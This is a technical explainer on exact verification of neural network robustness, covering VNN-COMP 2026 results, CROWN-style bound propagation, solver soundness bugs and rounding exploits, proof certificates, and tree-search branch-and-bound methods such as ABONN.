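VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, gives the broadest measurements of exact solvers on large networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. Many of those cases involve small networks, including 1,080 that involve sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters.

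α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. How much of the input may change and how the network was trained often affect the results more than the network's size does.

### The rules

A case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually that no change to a given image within a fixed radius alters the network's answer. The solver only has to decide whether the safe radius is larger than this fixed radius, without computing the safe radius itself. Each such decision is one step of the halving procedure that Carlini and colleagues ran with Reluplex.

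A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof of safety or a valid adversarial example, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores 0 for a timeout or an "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and infers safety from the samples, was right on 19 of the 21 cases in one benchmark and scored −110 points on it.

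The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which means the 18 cases on VGG-16 count as much as the 1,080 on sentence classifiers. Tools get no bonus for speed, but the time limits are short because most benchmarks have a total budget of six hours. For the residual networks and the transformers, the limit is 100 seconds per case, so "unsolved" means unsolved in 100 seconds on one rented machine. Most teams chose a machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. They also chose their tools' settings, so a newcomer might get worse results.

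α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 points in the main track, and Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

### Bound propagation with intervals and with lines

α,β-CROWN relies on bound propagation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron from the lowest and highest values in the layer before.

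The first proofs about the two-input network used this method. At radius 0.16, it gives an upper bound of 0.22 + 0.32 = 0.54 on class B's score. This is above class A's 0.34, so the method cannot prove that the radius is safe, even though it is.

CROWN, the method from which the solver takes its name, uses linear formulas instead of separate ranges:

1. It computes the range of each ReLU's input, which shows which ReLUs are undecided.
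2. It writes the margin as a formula in the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. It replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU lowers the margin, the line lies above it, and if the ReLU raises the margin, the line lies below it.
4. It substitutes the formulas for the layer before and repeats the replacement until only the input values are left.
5. It evaluates the final formula at the worst corner of the region.

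If the result is positive, the region is safe. In the example, this method gives B's score an upper bound of about 0.84·x1 − 0.16·x2 − 0.005, which is at most 0.43. This is lower than 0.54 because x2 raises the first ReLU and lowers the second, and the two effects partly cancel in the formula.

In a deep network, the solver must also compute the ranges in step 1 by working back from each hidden neuron to the inputs, so these intermediate ranges can take most of the computation.

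### What α and β do

The best line above an undecided ReLU is fixed, because it has to join the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The line below can be any α·z, where z is the ReLU's input and α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − z/2 and z lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0, at z = 0. With α = 0, the lower bound is −z/2, which can be as low as −0.5. With α = 1, it is z/2, which can also be as low as −0.5. With α = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.

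α,β-CROWN adjusts all these slopes together by gradient ascent, changing them step by step in the direction that raises the lower limit on the margin. Attacks use the same kind of optimisation, but on the input. An attack that stops early may miss an adversarial example, whereas every choice of slopes gives a valid limit, so the solver can stop at any point and keep the best one.

If the best limit is still negative, the solver splits an undecided ReLU. The β in its name refers to how it uses the split. In the "on" case of the last example, the margin is z/2, which is −0.5 at z = −1, but the split excludes that value because z can't be negative when the ReLU is on. The solver therefore subtracts β·z from the margin, where β is at least 0. This never raises the margin for the remaining values of z, so the minimum of z/2 − β·z over the original range is still a valid limit. With β = 0.5, this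 minimum is 0, which is exact.

With a single neuron, it would be simpler to restrict z to the range from 0 to 1. In a real network, z depends on many inputs, and a split cuts the region at an angle, as the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0.9 does in the two-input network. The best point on one side of such a cut might not be a corner of the box. Subtracting β·z keeps the region a box, so step 5 still works.

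A split can also narrow the ranges of other neurons. At radius 0.16, if the first ReLU of the two-input network is on and the solver keeps the old range for the second, it can only limit B's score to 0.38, which isn't enough, so it has to split again. If it first uses x1 + x2 ≥ 0.9 to narrow the range of x1 − x2, as in the hand calculation in the last section, the limit is 0.33 and this half is finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' description of Clip-and-Verify, an addition that tightens intermediate limits in this way. The developers say it can reduce both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

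The solver can also save work by adding cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude combinations of ReLU states, including combinations that the search has already ruled out elsewhere. Another way to save work, on smaller networks, is to compute tight ranges for the neurons and then solve the problem as a mixed-integer program like that of Tjeng and colleagues.

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases at once. A solver that runs a separate linear program for each case can't use that hardware nearly as well. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers concluded that the best tools combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

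### Why tools attack before they try to prove

If a region contains an adversarial example, it can't be proved safe, and a solver could spend its whole time limit looking for a proof. Many tools therefore run a quick attack first. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, starts with a fixed number of sample inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs the gradient attack PGD and then tries bound propagation without splitting.

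An early attack can save considerable time. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, α,β-CROWN usually refuted a case in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, while many of its proofs took 20 to 40 seconds.

A simple attack finds most of the adversarial examples in these benchmarks. On the residual networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple refuted 33 cases, as many as α,β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet it refuted 35, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN and 39 for Vibecheck. But it proved none of the cases on either collection, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of this gap.)

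Gradient attacks do worse on networks designed to resist them. SoundnessBench includes adversarial examples deliberately made hard for such attacks to find. SuperSimple refuted none of the benchmark's 60 cases, while α,β-CROWN refuted 45.

A game-based search such as SafeCV or DeepGame could replace the initial attack, but it could score only on unsafe cases. These were about a fifth of the cases that α,β-CROWN solved on CIFAR-100. The search would score nothing on the vision transformers, because no tool found an adversarial example for them.

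### Results by architecture

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image benchmarks.

| Networks | Cases | Proved safe | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Convolutional networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

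The table shows how the solver does on difficult images. It doesn't measure how robust the networks are, because the benchmarks are not random samples of images. For the residual networks and the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that basic CROWN could already prove safe. The team also decided roughly how many unsafe cases to keep, about 18% for CIFAR-100 and almost none for the transformers.

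### Residual networks

A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The two CIFAR-100 networks and the TinyImageNet network each have eight of these blocks and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional layers and is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design.

α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 cases and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet cases. TinyImageNet has three times as many input values and twice as many classes to rule out, so neither of these makes a benchmark harder by itself.

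The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, so they suit this kind of verifier. The results show that exact solvers can handle a standard architecture with millions of parameters, but they do not show that the solvers could handle a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Ladner and colleagues give no radius or accuracy for these networks, so they are hard to compare with the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, which misclassified 73% of its test images.

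### VGG-16, from one pixel to all of them

The 18 VGG-16 cases range from changing one pixel of an ImageNet photograph to changing all 150,528 of its values. The benchmark's creator chose the images and the pixels at random.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. For 15 of them, α,β-CROWN took between about 9 and 26 seconds, but the other three took 1,051, 1,102 and 1,103 seconds. If the six-hour budget is divided equally, the limit was 1,200 seconds, so even the winner came close to missing these.

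All 18 cases use the same weights, so the hundredfold difference in time must come from the regions and the images. Ladner and colleagues don't say how many pixels may change in each case, but the three slow cases probably have the largest regions, since they come last on the list, after several whose times rise gradually.

When the input region is small, most of this enormous network is irrelevant to the solver. Changing one pixel affects the first convolution, which uses 3-by-3 windows, at only 9 of its 50,176 positions, and the second at 25. Neurons at all other positions in these layers have fixed values, which the solver can compute by running the network once. The change spreads in later layers, but many of the ReLUs it reaches may still be fixed on or off.

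### Vision transformers

A vision transformer uses attention to compute how much each patch of an image should influence the others, and each attention head does this separately. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then puts the results through softmax, which involves exponentials and a division.

Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, the line above it is at most 0.5 too high. For the product of two values that each lie between −1 and 1, any linear lower limit is at least 1 too low when both values are 0. Splitting also helps less than it does for a ReLU, which is exactly linear on each half once split, so that a ReLU network needs only finitely many splits. A product or an exponential stays curved after every split, although the lines fit better each time, so the search may never end if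 the smallest margin is exactly zero.

The α,β-CROWN team made the competition's transformers very small for this reason. The table compares them with ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer that Krone and colleagues attacked with RIBA.

| Network | Layers | Attention heads | Patches | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, without interval training | 2 | 3 | 4 | about 70,000 |
| Competition, with slight interval training | 3 | 3 | 16 | about 70,000 |
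| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 12 per layer | 196 | about 86 million |

The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a number computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which after training multiplies and shifts by fixed amounts. The resulting networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far below what ordinary networks achieve.

The radius is only 1/255. The team excluded every image on which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 attempts of 100 steps each, and every image that a simple bound could prove safe. Of the 200 cases left, α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. The entrant ACT reported all 200 as safe. Many of the 77 cases that α,β-CROWN left unresolved are probably safe too, since such a thorough attack failed on them, but the failed attack doesn't prove that they are.

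The low score may be due to how these transformers were trained as well as to attention. They were trained mainly on attacked images, which often makes networks hard to verify. The benchmark has no convolutional network with the same training and accuracy, so the two effects can't be separated.

Some researchers are working towards verifying much larger transformers. In 2026, for example, NeuralSAT's developers published ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

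### Certified training and its timeouts

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built the most informative benchmark for accurate networks. It uses six seven-layer convolutional networks, trained to be both accurate and easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain the idea behind this kind of training in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Adversarial training reduces the error on attacked images, which is a lower bound on the worst-case error in the region of allowed perturbations. Certified training reduces an upper bound on that error, computed by bound propagation. The best current methods combine the two.

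These methods generally use interval bounds for the upper limit, even though they are much looser than CROWN's linear bounds. According to Melis and colleagues, training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training objective change abruptly, which makes it harder to optimise.

Before choosing the competition cases, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, which are the 60,000 tasks from the first section. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts alone amount to almost 35 days of computing on one machine.

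| Images and L∞ radius | Width | Correct without attack | Proved safe | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

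For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, there are too many timeouts to tell which network is more robust. The standard network is safe on at least 66.04% of images, and on 72.62% if every timeout is safe. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The standard network has a larger share of images proved safe, but the wide one could be safe on up to 8.6 percentage points more images. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major bottleneck for further progress in certified training.

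For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 images. The selection deliberately overrepresents hard images, so the solver's failure rate on all images can't be inferred from the 22 unsolved cases.

At least one of the cases α,β-CROWN left unsolved was unsafe. Vibecheck found an adversarial example for that image in 4.2 seconds.

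### Network size and region size

The benchmarks with the largest networks are among those that α,β-CROWN solved most completely.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators for driving scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
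| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

When there are only a few inputs, a solver can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of two inputs gives four smaller boxes, and on a small enough box almost every ReLU is fixed on or off. Doing the same with 3,072 inputs gives 2^3072 boxes. DeepGame's grid became unmanageable for the same reason, but a solver can switch to splitting ReLUs when there are too many inputs.

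Each step still takes longer on a larger network, because the solver has to pass its bounds through every layer. The fastest proofs on VGG-16 took about 9 seconds, while the fastest on TinyImageNet took less than 1 second. But the time per step, unlike the number of possible ReLU patterns, doesn't double with every added neuron.

Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, shows that difficulty can change while the function and the region stay the same. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs. For instance, if a ReLU is always on and its output z lies between 0.1 and 0.5, we can replace it with

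ReLU(z − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − z) + 0.3.

This always equals z, but both new ReLUs are undecided. The benchmark's 120 cases include both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, and PyRAT solved 94.

For a given network and image, a larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes a proof harder, but it also makes an adversarial example easier to find. The traffic-sign benchmark shows the second effect. It uses networks with mostly binary weights and tests each image at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 cases, proved none and left 9 unsolved. If the results are in order of radius, as the running times suggest, eight of the nine unsolved cases have the smallest radius. At larger radii, the solver usually found an adversarial example within a few seconds.

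The hardest cases are therefore often those with a radius close to the image's safe radius. Loose limits can't prove the region safe when the radius is slightly smaller, because the smallest margin is close to zero. If the radius is slightly larger, an attack can easily fail, as PGD did in tests by Tjeng and colleagues.

How a network is trained can affect the difficulty of verifying it more than the radius does. In Kaulen's tests on CIFAR-10, verification of the standard network timed out on 6.58% of images at radius 2/255 and on only 1.34% at 8/255, although the second region is four times as wide in every direction. The two figures come from different networks, and training for the larger radius produced one that is much less accurate but easier to verify. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 and made no difference at 8/255.

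### Little measurable progress since 2025

The 2025 competition also included the residual-network, VGG-16 and transformer benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 31 more CIFAR-100 cases in 2026 than in 2025, but almost the same number of cases as before on the other three benchmarks.

The organisers may not have used the same images in both years. On a benchmark about aircraft parts, for example, several tools solved all 62 cases both times, but the number of safe cases rose from 39 to 45. A tool's score can therefore change because the cases became easier or harder.

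NeuralSAT offers a partial check, because the two competition reports list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, changes in its results mostly reflect changes in the cases or the machines.

| Cases solved, out of 200 | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2025 | NeuralSAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 129 | 160 | 112 | 137 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 175 | 177 | 153 | 136 |
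| Vision transformers | 125 | 123 | 67 | 63 |

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN gained 31 cases and NeuralSAT gained 25, so most of α,β-CROWN's gain probably came from an easier set of images. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN gained 2 while NeuralSAT lost 17, which suggests that α,β-CROWN improved there. Both solved slightly fewer transformer cases than the year before.

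## When an exact solver gives a wrong answer

Running the network once is enough to check an adversarial example, but a verdict of "safe" usually comes with no evidence that can be checked, so it is only as reliable as the solver's code and arithmetic. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs are inevitable.

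The usual safeguard is to compare tools. If one tool reports a region as safe and another finds an adversarial example in it, the first is wrong. But if no tool finds one, the comparison can't expose a false "safe". *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened in the 2023 competition. No entrant could refute any of the vision-transformer cases, and Marabou reported all of them as safe. Those verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

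### Planted adversarial examples

SoundnessBench tests for false "safe" verdicts with networks whose adversarial examples are known in advance. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random inputs of 10 to 75 values. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted one adversarial example near each. Every value of the planted example differs from the original by 98% to 100% of the permitted radius, so the example lies close to a corner of the permitted region. Ten other inputs have no planted example, so developers can't assume that every case is unsafe.

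The training has two conflicting goals. The network has to misclassify the planted examples, but it also has to withstand attacks everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues used two techniques to achieve both:

- The training stops rewarding the wrong class once it leads by 0.01. A larger lead makes the planted example easier for attacks to find.
- The network trains on the attacks from the last 300 rounds, not just the latest. With only the latest round, none of the planted examples stayed hidden.

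Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept the 206 of 260 planted examples that these attacks missed. The misclassified regions are tiny. In one network with a radius of 0.5, the planted examples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input.

They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The table lists the networks on which a tool reported "safe" despite a planted counterexample. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for splitting neurons and the second is for splitting the input region.

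| Network | Planted examples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither supports the vision transformers.

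α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, then moves the window along. Both tools compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the bug, but the episode shows that two solvers can agree because they share a fault. Marabou's developers suspect a problem with the optimisation software Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

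A solver can also pass this test with a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark exposed it. In one experiment, the solvers discarded a random share of the cases produced by each split. On the four networks tested, no false "safe" appeared until that share reached at least 38%. In another, the solvers shrank the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons. Shrinking the region by more than 2% excludes the planted example, but the first false verdict came at 26%. Below these thresholds, the broken solvers probably still couldn't finish a proof in the 100 seconds allowed, so they timed out instead of returning a wrong answer.

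### Cases that are safe by construction

Troxell and colleagues test for the opposite error, in which a safe case is reported as "unsafe". Their 225 cases come from nine constructions that are meant to guarantee safety while making it hard to prove.

One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that can't both output 0, such as ReLU(0.1 + z) and ReLU(0.1 − z), where z lies between −1 and 1. Their inputs add up to 0.2, so the larger output is at least 0.1. A solver that treats each ReLU separately has to allow for both outputs being 0. The correct class's score is the smallest result over many such pairs, and all other classes score 0, so the correct class always scores highest.

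Another construction begins with a layer that computes t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) for each input value x, which equals t whenever x is between a and b. If the permitted range lies between a and b, the rest of the network, however large, receives the same numbers for every input in the region.

The known answers are less certain for two of the nine constructions. For 22 polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a class boundary inside the region from 50 random starting points and kept the case if they found none, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is no boundary. Another 31 cases use a fixed share of the exact safe radius, from half of it to more than 99.9%. Optimisation software computes the exact radius with rounding errors, which could matter for the cases whose radius is closest to the exact one.

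Marabou wrongly reported five cases as unsafe, NeuralSAT reported two, and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, reported one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances, which let a program ignore small violations of a constraint.

Testing only safe cases can't expose a verifier that wrongly reports "safe", so they also tried radii slightly above the exact one. This revealed a bug in a popular verifier, which they don't name. A region is unsafe if any rival class can win somewhere in it. The verifier checked the possible violations in turn but kept only the last result, so if an earlier rival could win and the last could not, it reported "safe". The developers have since fixed the bug.

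### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A solver without bugs can still give a wrong answer about a deployed network, because most proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, while the deployed version rounds after every operation.

The two-input network from the first section shows how large the difference can be. Class A always scores 0.34. Suppose someone writes this score as (2^24 + 0.34) − 2^24, which is the same real number. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2^24 + 0.34 rounds to 2^24, so the program gives class A a score of 0. Class B never scores less than 0 and wins ties, so the program outputs B for every input, including the original one. The proof that the network is safe within distance 0.16 is still correct for real numbers. The problem disappears in double precision, which keeps more digits and gives A a score of almost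 exactly 0.34, or in single precision if the program computes (2^24 − 2^24) + 0.34 instead.

Researchers have exploited rounding in two ways. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the software that solves mixed-integer programs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) uses differences between the solver's calculations and those of the running network, and presents an efficient way to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound.

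Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid the first problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds always contain the exact value. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that these bounds may not contain the value the deployed program computes, because the program may add the same numbers in a different order. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. Using exact arithmetic in the solver doesn't help, since the deployed program still rounds.

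Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations, and so can classify normally in one environment but give wrong answers for most inputs in another. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies at random, and they argue that such a verifier would need much more computation. Fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error, is one possible solution.

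These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In the three ordinary networks that Murray tested, rounding caused no false certificates at the usual radii. The risk is greatest when the user doesn't trust whoever supplied the network, or when the smallest margin is close to zero.

### Stricter checking in the 2026 competition

Rounding also complicates the check on adversarial examples. In earlier competitions, an example could violate the constraints slightly and still count. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct. In the two-input network, for instance, the region of radius 0.16996 is safe. At (0.56996, 0.23004), class B scores 0.33992, just under A's 0.34. With a tolerance of 0.0001, this point would count as an adversarial example, although a proof that the region is safe would also be correct.

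Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that reported "safe". If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool.

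The second category is for borderline cases such as (0.57, 0.23), the nearest adversarial example in the two-input network. In exact arithmetic, the two classes tie at this point and the tie goes to B. But a double-precision program computes 0.57 − 0.23 as slightly less than 0.34, so it outputs A. The new rule makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on rounding because the reference program rounds too.

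Solvers in the main track received 1,135 penalties, including 955 for the early prototype Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues count wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples together, so these are not all false "safe" verdicts. On a power-grid benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 cases safe, and Agate received 15 penalties. Only seven cases were not proved safe, so at least eight of Agate's penalties must be for cases that were, where it presumably reported a violation it couldn't demonstrate.

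α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT received eight. In the 2025 version, as Kaulen and colleagues report, every case was unsafe, and a team that knew this could avoid penalties by never answering "safe". The 2026 version almost certainly includes safe cases, because five tools each received credit for 14 proofs.

### "Safe" verdicts that nobody refuted

The penalties probably understate the number of false "safe" verdicts, because a tool is penalised for one only if another tool finds a valid adversarial example. Otherwise, the verdict counts as correct. On the image generators for driving scenes, SobolBox received credit for nine "safe" verdicts, but no other tool proved more than eight cases, so at least one of the nine is probably supported only by SobolBox's samples.

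There is a larger doubt about the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 cases as safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. That lead is surprising because ACT proved only 35 cases on the CIFAR-100 residual networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Marabou also had a perfect result on the transformer benchmark in 2023, which turned out to be unsound. ACT's verdicts may still all be true, since a strong attack had already failed on every image. But no other tool could prove all of them, and they earned ACT the top score on the benchmark.

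The organisers plan to use known answers where a benchmark has them, which would make SoundnessBench a stricter test. They have also adopted a new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0. The old format had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted different inputs. A solver that parses a property incorrectly can prove the wrong statement even if its mathematics is correct.

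### Proof certificates

A solver can make a "safe" verdict checkable by writing down its proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou does this. The proof is a tree of case splits, and each branch ends with a combination of linear inequalities that produces a contradiction.

For the two-input network at radius 0.16, x1 is at most 0.56 and x2 lies between 0.24 and 0.56. A certificate needs only four cases:

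- **Both ReLUs off:** B scores 0.
- **Only the first on:** B scores x1 + x2 − 0.9, at most 0.22.
- **Only the second on:** B scores x1 − x2, at most 0.32.
- **Both on:** B scores 2·x1 − 0.9, at most 0.22.

B would need 0.34 to win, so each case contradicts the assumption that an adversarial example exists. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and repeats the additions. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the proof. If a rounding error made the solver close a case wrongly, the additions don't produce a contradiction and the user gets a warning.

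The main drawback of certificates is their size. A proof that needs 20 splits on every branch has about a million final cases. If each case stores one eight-byte number for each of 4,000 inequalities, the certificate takes up over 30 gigabytes. A method that always produced short certificates would prove that NP = coNP, settling a major open problem in complexity theory. Writing certificates also slows the solver down. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), certificates use a lot of memory, and the solver has to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%.

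The checker also has to be correct. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to prove the checker itself correct. This extra reliability makes checking slower, and an early version (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023) let users speed it up by using unverified data structures or accepting parts of a proof unchecked.

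The 2026 competition didn't require certificates for "safe" verdicts, so a tool could score on VGG-16 and the residual networks without providing one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal. Even a perfect certificate for a real-number network doesn't cover the effects of rounding in the deployed program.

### An attack as a second check

An independent attack can cover part of that gap, because it can run on the deployed program itself. Any adversarial example it finds there is a real error, whatever its cause. Neither a black-box search such as SafeCV nor a trained attack policy relies on the solver's bounds or its assumptions about rounding.

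A failed attack adds little support for the verdict, because millions of PGD steps missed all 206 planted examples. A grid search would do no better. In the network with 25 inputs and radius 0.5, finding a pocket that extends 0.00026 in each direction would take a grid spacing of about 0.0005, which means 2,000 values per input and roughly 10^82 grid points. Even a search restricted to the outermost 2% of each range would have to check about 10^40 points.

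If the region really is safe, an attack can't expose a faulty proof either, because there is no adversarial example to find. The bug remains until it produces a false verdict on another network. Checking the solver's intermediate results can catch such bugs earlier. ACT's developers describe a test that runs sample inputs through the network and compares the resulting values with the solver's bounds. A single value outside its bounds proves that the solver is wrong, even if the network's answer never changes.

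## Tree search and learning inside exact solvers

An exact solver that uses branch and bound repeatedly chooses which unsettled case to examine next and, if bound propagation can't settle that case, which ReLU to split. Recent programs use Monte Carlo tree search to choose the case and a trained policy to choose the ReLU. A bad choice in an exact solver wastes time but can't produce a false proof, whereas a bad move in an attack can cause it to miss an adversarial example. So far, the largest speedups have come on unsafe problems.

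### ABONN: tree search over cases

A basic solver examines cases in the order it created them, so it finishes each level of splits before starting the next. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ABONN, a program that starts with the cases most likely to contain an adversarial example, because finding one real adversarial example ends the search even if many cases are still open.

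Each node in ABONN's tree is a case, defined by the ReLUs that the solver has fixed as on or off. Bound propagation gives a lower limit p on the margin in that case. If p is negative, it also gives a candidate adversarial example, and ABONN runs the network on it to see whether it is real. The score of the case is

- −∞ if p is positive, because the case is safe
- +∞ if the candidate is a real adversarial example
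- λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min otherwise.

Here depth is the number of ReLUs fixed so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p_min is presumably the lowest limit found so far. Fukuda and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The score includes depth because bounds get tighter with each split, so a negative limit deep in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm. The depth term hardly matters in a large network. With 6,244 ReLUs, ten more levels add only 0.0008 to the score.

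Fukuda and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that has to stay above −2.5. The limit for the whole problem is −2.7, which is a false alarm, so ABONN splits a ReLU. The two halves have limits of −2.52 and −2.65, and both are false alarms too. The next round goes as follows:

1. **Scoring.** The halves have the same depth, so only the second term differs. With p_min = −2.7, it is 0.467 for the first half and 0.491 for the second.
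2. **Selection.** ABONN adds the bonus c√(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of nodes in the parent's part of the tree, n is the number in the child's part, and c is 0.2. Both halves get 0.30, so ABONN chooses the second.
3. **Expansion.** It splits another ReLU there and computes limits for the two new cases. One has a limit of −2 and a candidate that turns out to be real, so its score is +∞.
4. **Backpropagation.** Each parent takes the higher of its children's scores. The +∞ reaches the root and the search ends.

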